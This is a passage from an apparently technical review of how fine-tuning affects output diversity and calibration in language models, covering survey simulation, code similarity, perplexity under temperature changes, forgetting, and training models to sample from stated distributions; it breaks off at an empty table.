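Skobelev and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned checkpoints with 2 to 4 billion parameters using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, here less than 1% of the total. They then calculated R for every combination of a question and a demographic group with at least 60 respondents, about 34,500 in all. The human collision probability was the share of pairs of respondents who chose the same answer, and they calculated the model's directly from its probabilities for the option letters.

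The table gives the median R before training and the highest median at any size of training set:

| Starting checkpoint | GSS, before | GSS, highest | WVS, before | WVS, highest | ANES, before | ANES, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.95 | 2.42 | 1.92 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.19 | 2.92 | 2.72 | 2.53 | 2.43 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.97 |
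| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.34 |

Three of the four checkpoints started with a median R between 1.61 and 2.92, so they had about a third to two thirds as many effective choices as people. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median R was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. After training on all the data, it was between 0.99 and 1.02.

Fine-tuning on a small sample made Qwen3.5-2B worse on the GSS. Its median R was almost exactly right before training, but rose to 2.22 before larger samples brought it back down. Qwen3.5-4B also got worse on ANES before it improved. This may have happened because a few answers can teach a model which letters are popular without showing it how much people disagree. A developer who has only a small sample should check that fine-tuning hasn't narrowed distributions that were already about right.

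A median R of 1 is weak evidence that a model has learned what people think. Raising the temperature also lowers R, so a collapsed checkpoint could often reach 1 without any training. And 3,000 examples can't cover the 18,270 combinations of question and group in the GSS evaluation. After that many examples, the models had probably learned more about how divided people tend to be than about how each group's answers are split.

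The total variation distance between the model's and the respondents' distributions is better evidence. Its median ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 before training and from 0.06 to 0.11 after training on all the data, so in a typical case the final models put 6% to 11% of their probability on the wrong options. The distance kept falling almost steadily as the training sets grew, so the models were becoming more accurate and not just flatter.

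The median also hides spread, since R could have a median of 1 if half the groups were far too narrow and the other half far too flat. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also report the absolute gap in collision probability. Its median fell from 0.07–0.63 to 0.02–0.03, so the typical group was not far off in either direction, though a minority could still have large errors. The final median KL divergences, 0.012 to 0.045 nats, would have allowed typical gaps of 0.11 to 0.21.

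These comparisons include respondents whose answers the models had trained on. The median R was slightly higher, at 1.03 to 1.08, when the comparison used only people whose answers were not used for training or validation. But those people belonged to the same demographic groups and had answered the same questions.

### Do the gains carry over to new questions?

Researchers who simulate surveys usually want to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. To test this case, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned four pretrained models of up to 70 billion parameters on 3,229 questions. They used soft targets, which are the percentages of a group that chose each option. They then tested the models on other surveys with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along an ordered scale of answers to match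 the distribution of people's answers.

Fine-tuning cut the distance by 32% to 46% relative to the best alternative methods. For Llama-3-70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on one set of new questions. Giving every option equal probability would have produced a distance of 0.178, and the noise in sampling people sets a floor of 0.031, so a substantial error remained. Among the training targets that Suh and colleagues compared, using only each group's most popular answer gave the worst results, as one would expect from the board-game experiment.

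Part of the gain may come from learning what survey answers generally look like. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models to predict what share of people in each country choose each answer. Training raised the similarity between Llama3-8B-Instruct's predictions and the real answers from 0.61 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.79, so about four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the country. The models' predictions were also less accurate for new questions than for new countries, and they varied less between countries than people's answers do.

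Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, reports what looks like the opposite result. Ziaei trained models on 15 questions from the World Values Survey, tested them on six others, and divided the standard deviation of each model's answers by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary too little. After SFT, the ratio for Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 0.73 to 0.68, even though the model's answers moved closer to the human distribution overall. After DPO, the ratio for Tulu 3 70B, an open model, fell from 0.64 to 0.50, and its ratio for Nigeria fell to 0.11.

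Much of the conflict over SFT may come from the decoding method. Ziaei mainly used greedy decoding. If 60% of the people who fit a description would say "yes", a perfectly calibrated model decoded this way would say "yes" for all of them and appear to have collapsed. The prompts also described individual respondents in about 60 words, so the same prompt would rarely have appeared with different answers.

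Greedy decoding doesn't explain the DPO result, however, because sampling Tulu at temperature 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers. DPO doesn't train a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data, so the square-root bound is no reason to expect that more data would help. Reinforcement learning was even worse, and the ratio for Qwen fell to 0.21 when Ziaei rewarded each answer according to its popularity in the country concerned, because always giving the most popular answer earns the most reward.

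Realistic variety also doesn't make simulated people behave like real ones. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) simulated the 929 participants of an experiment in which people chose whether to attack a defended target. GPT-4.1 produced only 19 different patterns of belief about the defences, while the human participants had 340. Fine-tuning on data from about 30 people raised this to 244 or 374, depending on how the researchers chose them. But none of the fine-tuned models reproduced the original study's regression coefficients, which describe how participants' responses depended on what the defender had disclosed and on other factors.

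### Computer programs

Two people seldom write exactly the same program, so Skobelev and colleagues used a similarity score for their test on CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest problems and human submissions. They converted each program to a syntax tree, which represents its structure without comments, formatting or variable names. They then counted the fewest nodes that one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into another. If that number is d, and the trees have m and n nodes, the similarity is

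k = 1 − d / (m + n)

In one example, two solutions to a problem about divisors had 34 nodes each and differed by two edits, which gave them a similarity of 0.97. R is the average similarity among a model's programs divided by the average among accepted human solutions.

They fine-tuned the same four checkpoints on accepted Python solutions, then sampled 32 programs per problem at temperature 1. The table compares the same problems before and after training, and also gives the share of programs that were valid Python:

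| Starting checkpoint | Median R, before | Median R, after | Valid, before | Valid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |

This is the clearest case of fine-tuning correcting errors in both directions with the same data. It made gemma-3-4b-it more varied and the two Qwen models less varied, while gemma-2-2b-it, whose R was already close to 1, hardly changed. These ratios aren't comparable with those from the surveys, because similarity can't exceed 1 and this limits R. If human solutions have an average similarity of 0.5, for example, R can't exceed 2.

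The starting values for the Qwen models are less reliable. Skobelev and colleagues excluded programs that weren't valid Python, and Qwen3.5-4B produced so few valid ones before training that its comparison could include only 986 of 2,647 problems. This was probably because its default settings made it reason at length first.

The human solutions had also all passed the contest's tests, whereas the models' programs counted whether or not they worked. Some of the variety in the models' programs could therefore come from different mistakes. After training on the varied human solutions, the Gemma models wrote more invalid programs than before, a drawback that R doesn't measure.

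### Larger models and longer answers

The four models have at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. Springer, Advani and colleagues found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that SFT on low-entropy data often narrows the range of meanings in a model's output, and that this narrowing gets worse with scale. This doesn't contradict the survey results, but it suggests that a larger model may lose more of that range when the data have low entropy. Suh and colleagues' results with a 70-billion-parameter model are encouraging for surveys, though they measured distance from human answers, not R.

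Few tasks have so many human answers to each prompt. CodeNet averages nearly 600 accepted Python submissions per problem, and a survey question has a handful of options and thousands of respondents. Instruction datasets often have one response per prompt, and a story or essay prompt has far too many good answers to sample in this way.

Errors in diversity also multiply over a long response. Skobelev and colleagues consider 50 successive choices, each with 100 equally likely options and 1,000 training examples. The formula for copied frequencies gives an R of 1.099 for each choice, which looks well calibrated. For the whole response, however, it gives 1.099 to the power of 50, or about 112. Exact repeats would still almost never occur because there are so many possible responses, and the formula doesn't cover responses that are similar but not identical.

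## How held-out perplexity responds to sharpening and flattening

A page of ordinary text has only one continuation, whereas a survey question can have thousands of responses, so held-out perplexity is averaged over many documents. Researchers often use perplexity on general text to check whether fine-tuning has damaged a model. It can also help them judge whether training that widens a model's distributions has gone too far, but perplexity can fall for more than one reason.

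### How Paloma measures fit to text

The Paloma suite of Magnusson and colleagues contains about 124 million tokens from 16 sources. Seven are standard corpora, such as the web collection C4 and a set of Wikipedia articles. Five cover many narrow domains, including academic fields, 100 subreddits and 100 programming languages. One contains tweets in African-American and White-aligned English, and three come from fringe forums with a lot of hate speech. The sources contain 546 domains, defined by labels such as web addresses and file types. Most domains have about 100,000 tokens for validation and about as many for testing.

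Paloma pools the tokens of all the documents and computes perplexity as exp(−ℓ / T), where ℓ is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the actual tokens, and T is the number of tokens. The result depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so models with different vocabularies need another measure. Paloma uses bits per byte, which divides by the number of bytes B instead:

BPB = −ℓ / (B ln 2)

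Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 3.0 nats per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 3.6. Their perplexities are 20 and 37, but their total losses are 750 and 720 nats, or 1.08 and 1.04 bits per byte, so the second model fits the passage slightly better.

Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma to compare pretrained models. They trained six models with a billion parameters each on different corpora, and their five guidelines are meant to make such comparisons fair:

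1. Remove any pretraining document that contains evaluation text.
2. Train the models on the data in the same order.
3. Sample enough text from each domain to keep the noise acceptable.
4. Use the same vocabulary, or bits per byte where that is impossible.
5. Handle details such as very long documents in the same way.

A starting checkpoint and its fine-tuned version share a vocabulary and a pretraining run, so comparing them satisfies most of these conditions automatically. Contamination can still affect the comparison. If the starting checkpoint had memorized some of the evaluation text, fine-tuning that weakened that memorization would raise perplexity even if the model predicted new text as well as before.

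Reported perplexity also depends on how it is averaged. Besides the pooled figure, Paloma reports the mean of the per-domain perplexities, which a single domain can dominate. A model trained only on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers from one source but 14 on academic papers from another. The first set contained a lot of LaTeX code, so its high perplexity reflects formatting more than the model's grasp of science.

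### Sharpening and flattening a correct model

Suppose the true probabilities of four possible next tokens are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model with exactly these probabilities has a perplexity of 3.60, the lowest possible. The table shows what happens when that model's temperature changes. The effective number of choices is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the model's own distribution, while perplexity is measured on real text, which follows the true probabilities.

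| Temperature | Probabilities | Effective choices | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.72, 0.23, 0.05, 0.003 | 2.07 | 5.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 2.94 | 3.88 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16 | 3.88 | 3.69 |
| 6.7 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.25, 0.22 | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| Very high | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Sharpening the model to temperature 0.5 raises its perplexity to 3.88. Flattening it back to the original probabilities lowers perplexity to 3.60, and flattening it further raises perplexity again, to 4.00 when all four tokens are equally likely. Perplexity therefore rises when the model departs from the target in either direction. If fine-tuning lowers a model's perplexity, the reason may be that the model was too sharp and became flatter. That would improve its fit without necessarily making it better at identifying which tokens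 are likely.

Unchanged perplexity is also ambiguous. The model at temperature 0.5 and the nearly uniform one at 6.7 have the same perplexity, so training could turn a model that is much too sharp into one that is much too flat and leave perplexity unchanged. This overshoot is easier to detect with a real vocabulary, because a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000.

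There is a simple test for the direction of the error. Write β for 1/τ, the number that multiplies the logits. The loss on an observed token y is then

L(β) = −β z_y + log Σ_v exp(β z_v)

and its derivative at β = 1 works out as

dL/dβ = −log q(y) − H(q)

At temperature 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to inverse temperature is the model's cross-entropy on the text minus its mean entropy. If the cross-entropy is higher, the model is too sharp for that text, and a slight increase in temperature lowers perplexity. If the entropy is higher, the model is too flat. For example, at temperature 0.5 the cross-entropy is 1.36 nats and the entropy is 1.08, so the model is too sharp. At temperature 2 they are 1.30 and 1.36, so it is too flat. The second derivative is a variance and so is never negative, so the loss can't have separate local minima at different temperatures.

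### Refitting the temperature

To separate excess sharpness from other errors, one can give each model its best temperature before comparing them. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, call the result calibrated perplexity:

PPL_T = exp( min_{τ>0} L(τ) )

where L(τ) is the average loss at temperature τ. A model can't improve this score just by becoming flatter or sharper overall.

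Suppose fine-tuning both sharpens the four-token model and swaps its two most probable tokens, giving probabilities of 0.30, 0.53, 0.13 and 0.03. Perplexity rises from 3.60 to 4.11, which is 0.133 nats of extra loss. Setting the new model's temperature to its best value, about 2.4, lowers perplexity to 3.69. This removes 0.107 nats, or 80% of the extra loss. The other 0.027 nats remain because no temperature can restore the original ranking of the tokens.

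Sukthanker and Cameron had to correct for temperature in a study of looping, which runs some of a model's layers more than once. They searched for the loop that most reduced the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B, a small post-trained model. The best loop reduced it by 17.1%, but raising the original model's temperature without a loop reduced it by 27.4%, or 0.32 nats. The loop had lowered perplexity by flattening the distributions of an overconfident model, while making its predictions worse. With each model at its own best temperature, the looped model had 12.2% higher perplexity than the original. It also solved only 59.2% of the problems in the MATH-500 set, compared with 68.2% for the original.

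A larger Qwen3 model wrote the reasoning, code and chat responses used as evaluation text in that experiment. The 27.4% therefore measures excess sharpness relative to another model's output, not to human writing. Human text is probably more varied, so the figure could be higher for human text.

Even an improvement in calibrated perplexity doesn't guarantee better answers. Sukthanker and Cameron used calibrated perplexity to select loops. The selected loops improved it at every model size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but clearly improved accuracy only at 8 billion.

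A model may be too sharp on dialogue and too flat on code, and no single temperature can correct both. The error that remains after refitting the temperature can therefore include sharpness errors in particular contexts as well as lost knowledge.

### Perplexity after instruction tuning and preference training

Ordinary post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting general text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the developers of GEM) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine corpora, including Wikipedia, web pages, recent news, instructions and chat transcripts. The RLHF models had higher perplexity on all nine, even the chat transcripts, which resemble the conversations the models were trained for. RLHF rewards good responses and doesn't train a model to match the frequencies in a corpus, which helps explain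 the result.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) also found higher perplexity after fine-tuning. Compared with their base models, perplexity was more than 4 points higher in Llama-7B-Chat and nearly 3 points higher in a version of OLMo-7B trained with DPO. A 4-point rise matters more when the starting perplexity is low. Going from 6 to 10 adds 0.51 nats per token to the loss, while going from 20 to 24 adds 0.18.

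The increase in perplexity was also uneven. The Llama base model was better at predicting source attributions and archival formatting, while the chat version was better at predicting many narrative and grammatical constructions. In both families, the post-trained model predicted conversational phrases better than the base model did. So the higher average perplexity partly reflects a shift toward some kinds of text at the expense of others.

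Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy and worsens its fit to human text. Lowering a base model's temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8 had the same two effects. In the Qwen2.5 family, entropy fell more and loss rose more in larger models, but this pattern did not hold across families.

The similarity suggests that excess sharpness contributes to the higher perplexity of instruction-tuned models. It can't show how much, because a model that had both sharpened and forgotten things would move in the same direction.

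### Is the model too sharp, or has it forgotten?

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) cites earlier work showing that next-token probabilities are fairly well calibrated after pretraining but less so after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It describes temperature scaling as a way to correct the calibration. If sharpness were the only problem, temperature scaling would recover the base model's perplexity.

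Li and colleagues tested for a deeper problem with the Shannon Game, in which a model guesses the next word in order of probability until it is right. Only the ranking of the guesses counts, so temperature has no effect on the score. They used LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the task is to predict the final word:

| Llama 2 model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
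| 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The RLHF models ranked the right word lower than the base models did, so excess sharpness can't be the only cause of their higher perplexity. But in the 70B model, the share of exact matches hardly changed, and most of the deterioration was in cases where the base model's top prediction was already wrong. The results also come from a single dataset of stories, and a model trained for conversation may assign more probability to something other than the end of a story.

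The researchers then trained the base and RLHF models further on each of the nine corpora, and the RLHF models still had higher perplexity. Further training should correct the overall scale of a model's logits fairly quickly, so the persistent gap is further evidence that RLHF changed more than sharpness. It doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because longer training might have closed the gap.

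Benchmark questions provide evidence of forgetting that doesn't depend on perplexity. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning. Larger models forgot somewhat less overall, with the forgetting score falling from 8.5 in the 3-billion-parameter model to 6.7 in the 32-billion one. In general knowledge, however, the 14-billion-parameter model had the highest score, at 23.4. Scores for questions about culture were much higher than the overall scores, between 11.7 and 16.5.

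A more basic reason not to use held-out perplexity as a test for mode collapse is that it measures a model's probabilities on human text, while users see text the model writes. Li and colleagues found that a model's probabilities can differ greatly between the two. When RLHF models continued their own responses, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human text, however, the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability (above one in 100 million) to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

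That count mostly reflects the far tail of the distribution, so it doesn't show that the RLHF models had higher entropy on human text. But it suggests that their extreme narrowness was largely confined to their own responses. A model could predict Wikipedia as well as its base model does and still give every user the same short story. Detecting this sameness requires sampling several responses to the same prompt.

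### How fine-tuning raises the loss on pretraining text

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) ran about 1,500 fine-tuning experiments to find out when the loss on general text begins to rise and what controls it. Comparisons of released models can't show either. They pretrained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, such as emails, legal opinions and mathematics. These were ordinary documents rather than instructions with responses, but training used the same cross-entropy loss as SFT.

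During a typical run, the loss on new text from the fine-tuning domain fell at first and then rose as the model overfitted. The loss on pretraining text rose throughout, even while the model was still improving at its new task, so stopping before the model overfits doesn't prevent all of the damage.

Bethune and colleagues measured the pretraining loss at the point where the model was best at the new task, and found that it followed the formula

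L_pt = L⁰_pt + A D^β / ((1 + B p) N)^α + E

where L⁰_pt is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the fraction of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain (β is no longer the inverse temperature). The formula implies that forgetting is worse in small models and with more fine-tuning data.

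With the constants for scientific papers and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the formula predicts that loss rises by 0.68 nats in the smallest model, which nearly doubles perplexity. In the largest model, the predicted rise is 0.11 nats, which increases perplexity by about 12%. If pretraining text makes up 1% of the mixture, the predicted rise in the smallest model drops to 0.22 nats. Bethune and colleagues describe 1% as enough to prevent forgetting, which fits the larger models better than the smallest one.

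A related method directly penalizes changes in the model's predictions. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, added a KL penalty on general text to the usual loss:

L = L_new + λ KL(p_old, p_new)

The first term is the cross-entropy on the fine-tuning data. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes differences between the next-token distributions before and after fine-tuning. In one experiment, a 205-million-parameter model was trained on educational web pages, then fine-tuned on mathematical text. The penalty almost eliminated the rise in loss on the web pages while still allowing the model to learn the mathematics. It worked about as well when the model itself generated the general text, which is useful because most developers don't publish their pretraining data.

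The penalty preserves both the sharpness of the old distributions and their ranking of tokens, at least on text like the sample. Its success shows that fine-tuning with cross-entropy doesn't have to make a model much worse at predicting general text. The exception was small models trained on an enormous amount of text for their size. These had little spare capacity, so new training overwrote some of what they had already learned.

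Marek and colleagues also found that low learning rates reduced forgetting but required many more training steps. In their mathematics experiment, LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

Researchers also use perplexity before fine-tuning to choose training data. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that SFT tended to help more when the training data had low perplexity under the base model. This perplexity measures how familiar the data were to the base model, not whether the fine-tuned model still fits general text.

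### When the average hides opposite changes

Perplexity depends on the mean loss per token, so a few very bad predictions can outweigh small improvements on many other tokens. Sharpening has this effect in the four-token example. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss on the most common token from 0.92 to 0.63 nats and leaves the loss on the second at 1.20. The loss rises from 1.61 to 2.01 on the third token and from 2.30 to 3.40 on the fourth. The sharper model does better on 40% of the text and worse on 30%, but its mean loss rises from 1.28 to 1.36.

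Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, recommend reporting percentiles of the loss along with the mean. The median describes a typical token, and the 95th percentile is the loss that only the worst 5% of tokens exceed. They tested the idea by training small models on children's stories. One model served as the teacher, and several students of the same size learned to reproduce its next-token distributions. Some students saw the full distribution, while others saw only the teacher's 40, 15 or 5 most probable tokens, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Another language model then rated the students' stories from 1 to 5:

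| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

Students trained on fewer of the teacher's top tokens predicted typical tokens better and rare ones worse. The top-5 student had the lowest median loss but a perplexity of 5.5, compared with 4.2 for the teacher. Its loss was above 10 nats on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.4% for the teacher. A loss that high means the model gave the actual token a probability below 0.00005.

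The top-5 student's stories also had the highest average rating. Its lead over the student trained on the full distribution was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was not. All the ratings were low. Each story was rated on its own, so the ratings don't measure how much a model's stories differ from one another, which the missing tail might have increased.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B 120 invented facts, then tested it on new phrasings of the questions. The model was most accurate after 4 of the 12 passes through the data:

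| | After 4 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.216 | 0.346 |
| Median loss | 0.00094 | 0.00010 |
| 95th percentile | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.8% |

Accuracy fell by only three percentage points, even though the mean loss rose by 60%, which looks like severe overfitting. Many of the worst losses came from fill-in-the-blank prompts, where the model predicted a question mark instead of the answer. It often gave the same facts correctly when the question had a different form.

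Guo and colleagues emphasize that the median followed the error rate much more closely than the mean did over the whole run. But the median was worse for choosing a checkpoint, because it kept falling until the end, while the mean and the 95th percentile were both lowest after 4 passes, when the model was most accurate.

The median has a more serious flaw as a measure of fit, because an overconfident model can score better on it. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 has a median loss of 0.51 nats and a mean loss of 0.67. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.999 has a median loss of 0.001 but a mean loss of 2.76. Guo and colleagues accept that the mean is the right measure when the goal is to match a distribution or to give rare tokens accurate probabilities. The percentiles are still useful for explaining a change in the mean.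 If the median falls while the 95th percentile rises, sharpening is a likely cause, and refitting the temperature can test this.

A lower Paloma perplexity after calibration training like that of Baldelli and colleagues calls for the same caution. Most of their starting checkpoints were already instruction-tuned and may have been too sharp for general text, so flattening alone could lower perplexity.

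## Fine-tuning on known probability distributions

A prompt that asks for a random draw from a stated distribution specifies the target, so researchers don't have to estimate it from human text or survey answers. They can measure how far a model's distribution is from the target, and whether fine-tuning brings it closer or only makes it flatter. They can also generate as much training data as they need by sampling from the target.

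### Skewed random numbers and names

In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked three chat models for a random number from 1 to 10 and a random English first name, 1,000 times each at temperature 1. Gemma-7B-instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat answered 5 more than 60% of the time, and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 8 more than a quarter of the time. No model produced all ten numbers. About 40% of Gemma's names were "Anya", which did not occur in a comparison sample of American babies born in 2022.

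Newer models have similar favourites. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model chose 7 in 97% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When 42 was forbidden, the model chose 37 in 52% of requests. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, requesting each number separately. Ten of the models failed on all 15.

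Language models can often identify a distribution that they fail to sample from correctly. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct usually identified a distribution's family and parameters correctly. But when a prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that frontier models can convert a random seed in the prompt into a draw from the target distribution, but fail when they sample directly. The error is therefore in the next-token probabilities, and a little training may be enough to make them match the distribution the model can already identify.

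### Training on all the valid answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was cross-entropy over complete answers:

L = −Σ_y p(y) log q(y)

Here p(y) is the target probability of answer y, q(y) is the model's, and the sum runs over all valid answers. For a random number from 1 to 10, each p(y) is 0.1. For names, the target was a sample of 200 American baby names. Training used LoRA and lasted at most 50 steps.

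Fine-tuning raised the entropy of the random numbers from 1.07–1.88 nats, depending on the model, to at least 2.28 (the maximum is 2.30). The entropy of the names rose from 3.2–4.0 nats to 5.7–5.8, compared with 6.4 in a sample of real names. Most of the names the models produced were not among the 200 in the training data, so the models had learned more than the list.

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained on five kinds of task and measured entropy on the sixth:

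| Task left out of training | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Days and dates | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Countries | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Fruits | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Occupations | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| First names | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

After Llama-2 was trained on names, countries, fruits, dates and occupations, its entropy on random numbers rose from the equivalent of 2.5 equally likely choices to about 15. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of writing and reasoning, barely changed.

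Training on the six short tasks also made longer text more varied. Among 1,000 fictional biographies by the original Llama-2, 284 were of someone called Evelyn, 764 gave 1985 as the year of birth, and 966 were of women. After the training, these numbers fell to 11, 211 and 762. The gender split became nearly even, at 487 women and 478 men, only after further training on balanced sets of attributes.

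These results can't show whether the models learned to match a distribution or only to spread probability evenly over the valid answers. As Baldelli and colleagues note, every set of targets in the released training data was uniform, and higher entropy over the valid answers always means a better fit to a uniform target. Telling these two possibilities apart requires target distributions of many shapes. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) likewise distinguishes diverse outputs from outputs calibrated to a target distribution.

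### Calibration Fine-Tuning

Baldelli and colleagues' method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, uses known probability distributions as targets. Each training prompt names a distribution and its parameters and asks for one random number and no other text. The 1,988 training prompts cover 24 distribution families, such as the normal, binomial and exponential. The researchers kept another 12 families for testing, including the Poisson, the Bernoulli (a single yes-or-no draw) and mixtures with up to four peaks. No training family has more than one peak inside its range.

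All 12 starting checkpoints had already been post-trained. They were five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), four Gemma-3 models (1 to 27 billion), two small Llama-3.2 models, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers turned off written reasoning in the models that had it, and again trained only LoRA weights.

A continuous distribution has infinitely many possible values, so the researchers replaced it with a finite list of numbers, each written to five decimal places. They gave each number the probability of the interval around it.

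### From answer probabilities to next-token targets

A number usually takes several tokens, but a model outputs a distribution over only one token at a time. Baldelli and colleagues used a prefix trie to convert one into the other. A prefix trie is a tree in which every branch adds a token, and answers that begin with the same tokens share a branch. If s is the text of the answer so far, the target for the next token v is

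p(v | s) = P(answer begins with s, then v) / P(answer begins with s)

For example, suppose the valid answers are 1, 12 and 3, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also that each digit is one token and that a special token marks the end of the answer. The targets are:

| Answer so far | Next token | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| (nothing) | 3 | 0.3 |
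| 1 | 2 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 |
| 1 | end | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 |
| 12 | end | 1 |
| 3 | end | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives back the probability of the answer. For 12, that is 0.7 × 0.71 × 1 = 0.5.

The targets are uncertain at the first token and certain after 12 or 3. Tokens that can't come next, such as letters and impossible digits, have a target of zero, so any probability the model gives them adds to the loss. Flattening every next-token distribution would therefore be a poor way to lower the loss.

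### Soft and hard targets

The soft-target version of the method trains on these probabilities directly. It draws one answer from the target distribution, measures the KL divergence from target to model at each token of that answer, and averages:

L_soft = (1/n) Σ_k KL( p(· | s_k), q(· | s_k) )

where n is the number of tokens, including the end marker, and s_k is the part of the answer before token k.

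Suppose a model's answer begins with 1 with probability 0.9 and with 3 with probability 0.1. After a 1, the model is equally likely to produce a 2 or stop. Its divergence from the target is 0.154 nats at the first token and 0.095 nats after a 1. Since 70% of draws from the target begin with 1, the expected total is 0.154 + 0.7 × 0.095, or 0.220 nats. Comparing the model's probabilities for the three complete answers (0.45, 0.45 and 0.1) with the target gives the same figure. The soft-target loss therefore has the same optimum as Zhang and colleagues' objective, and the methods differ mainly in their training data.

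The hard-target version is ordinary SFT. It draws an answer, say 12, and trains on its tokens with cross-entropy. Each prompt appeared 16 times per pass through the data, with a newly drawn answer each time, whereas the single-move models in the board-game experiment were trained on the same answer repeatedly. With enough draws, the two losses give nearly the same result.

Hard-target training took 1,988 steps, compared with 189 for soft-target training. The median run on four GPUs took 18 minutes for hard targets and 2 minutes for soft ones.

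### Sampling error on unfamiliar distributions

To test the models, Baldelli and colleagues requested 1,000 numbers for each of 36 prompts from the 12 held-out families, at temperature 1 and without truncation. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the target, then divided it by the width of the range containing the middle 90% of the target. An error of 0.1 means the samples would have to move by a tenth of that width, on average, to match the target. Even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.01 on a normal distribution, because 1,000 draws never match it exactly.

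The table gives the median error across the held-out families for half of the models, and the share of answers that were valid numbers:

| Starting checkpoint | Error, before | Soft | Hard | Valid, before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
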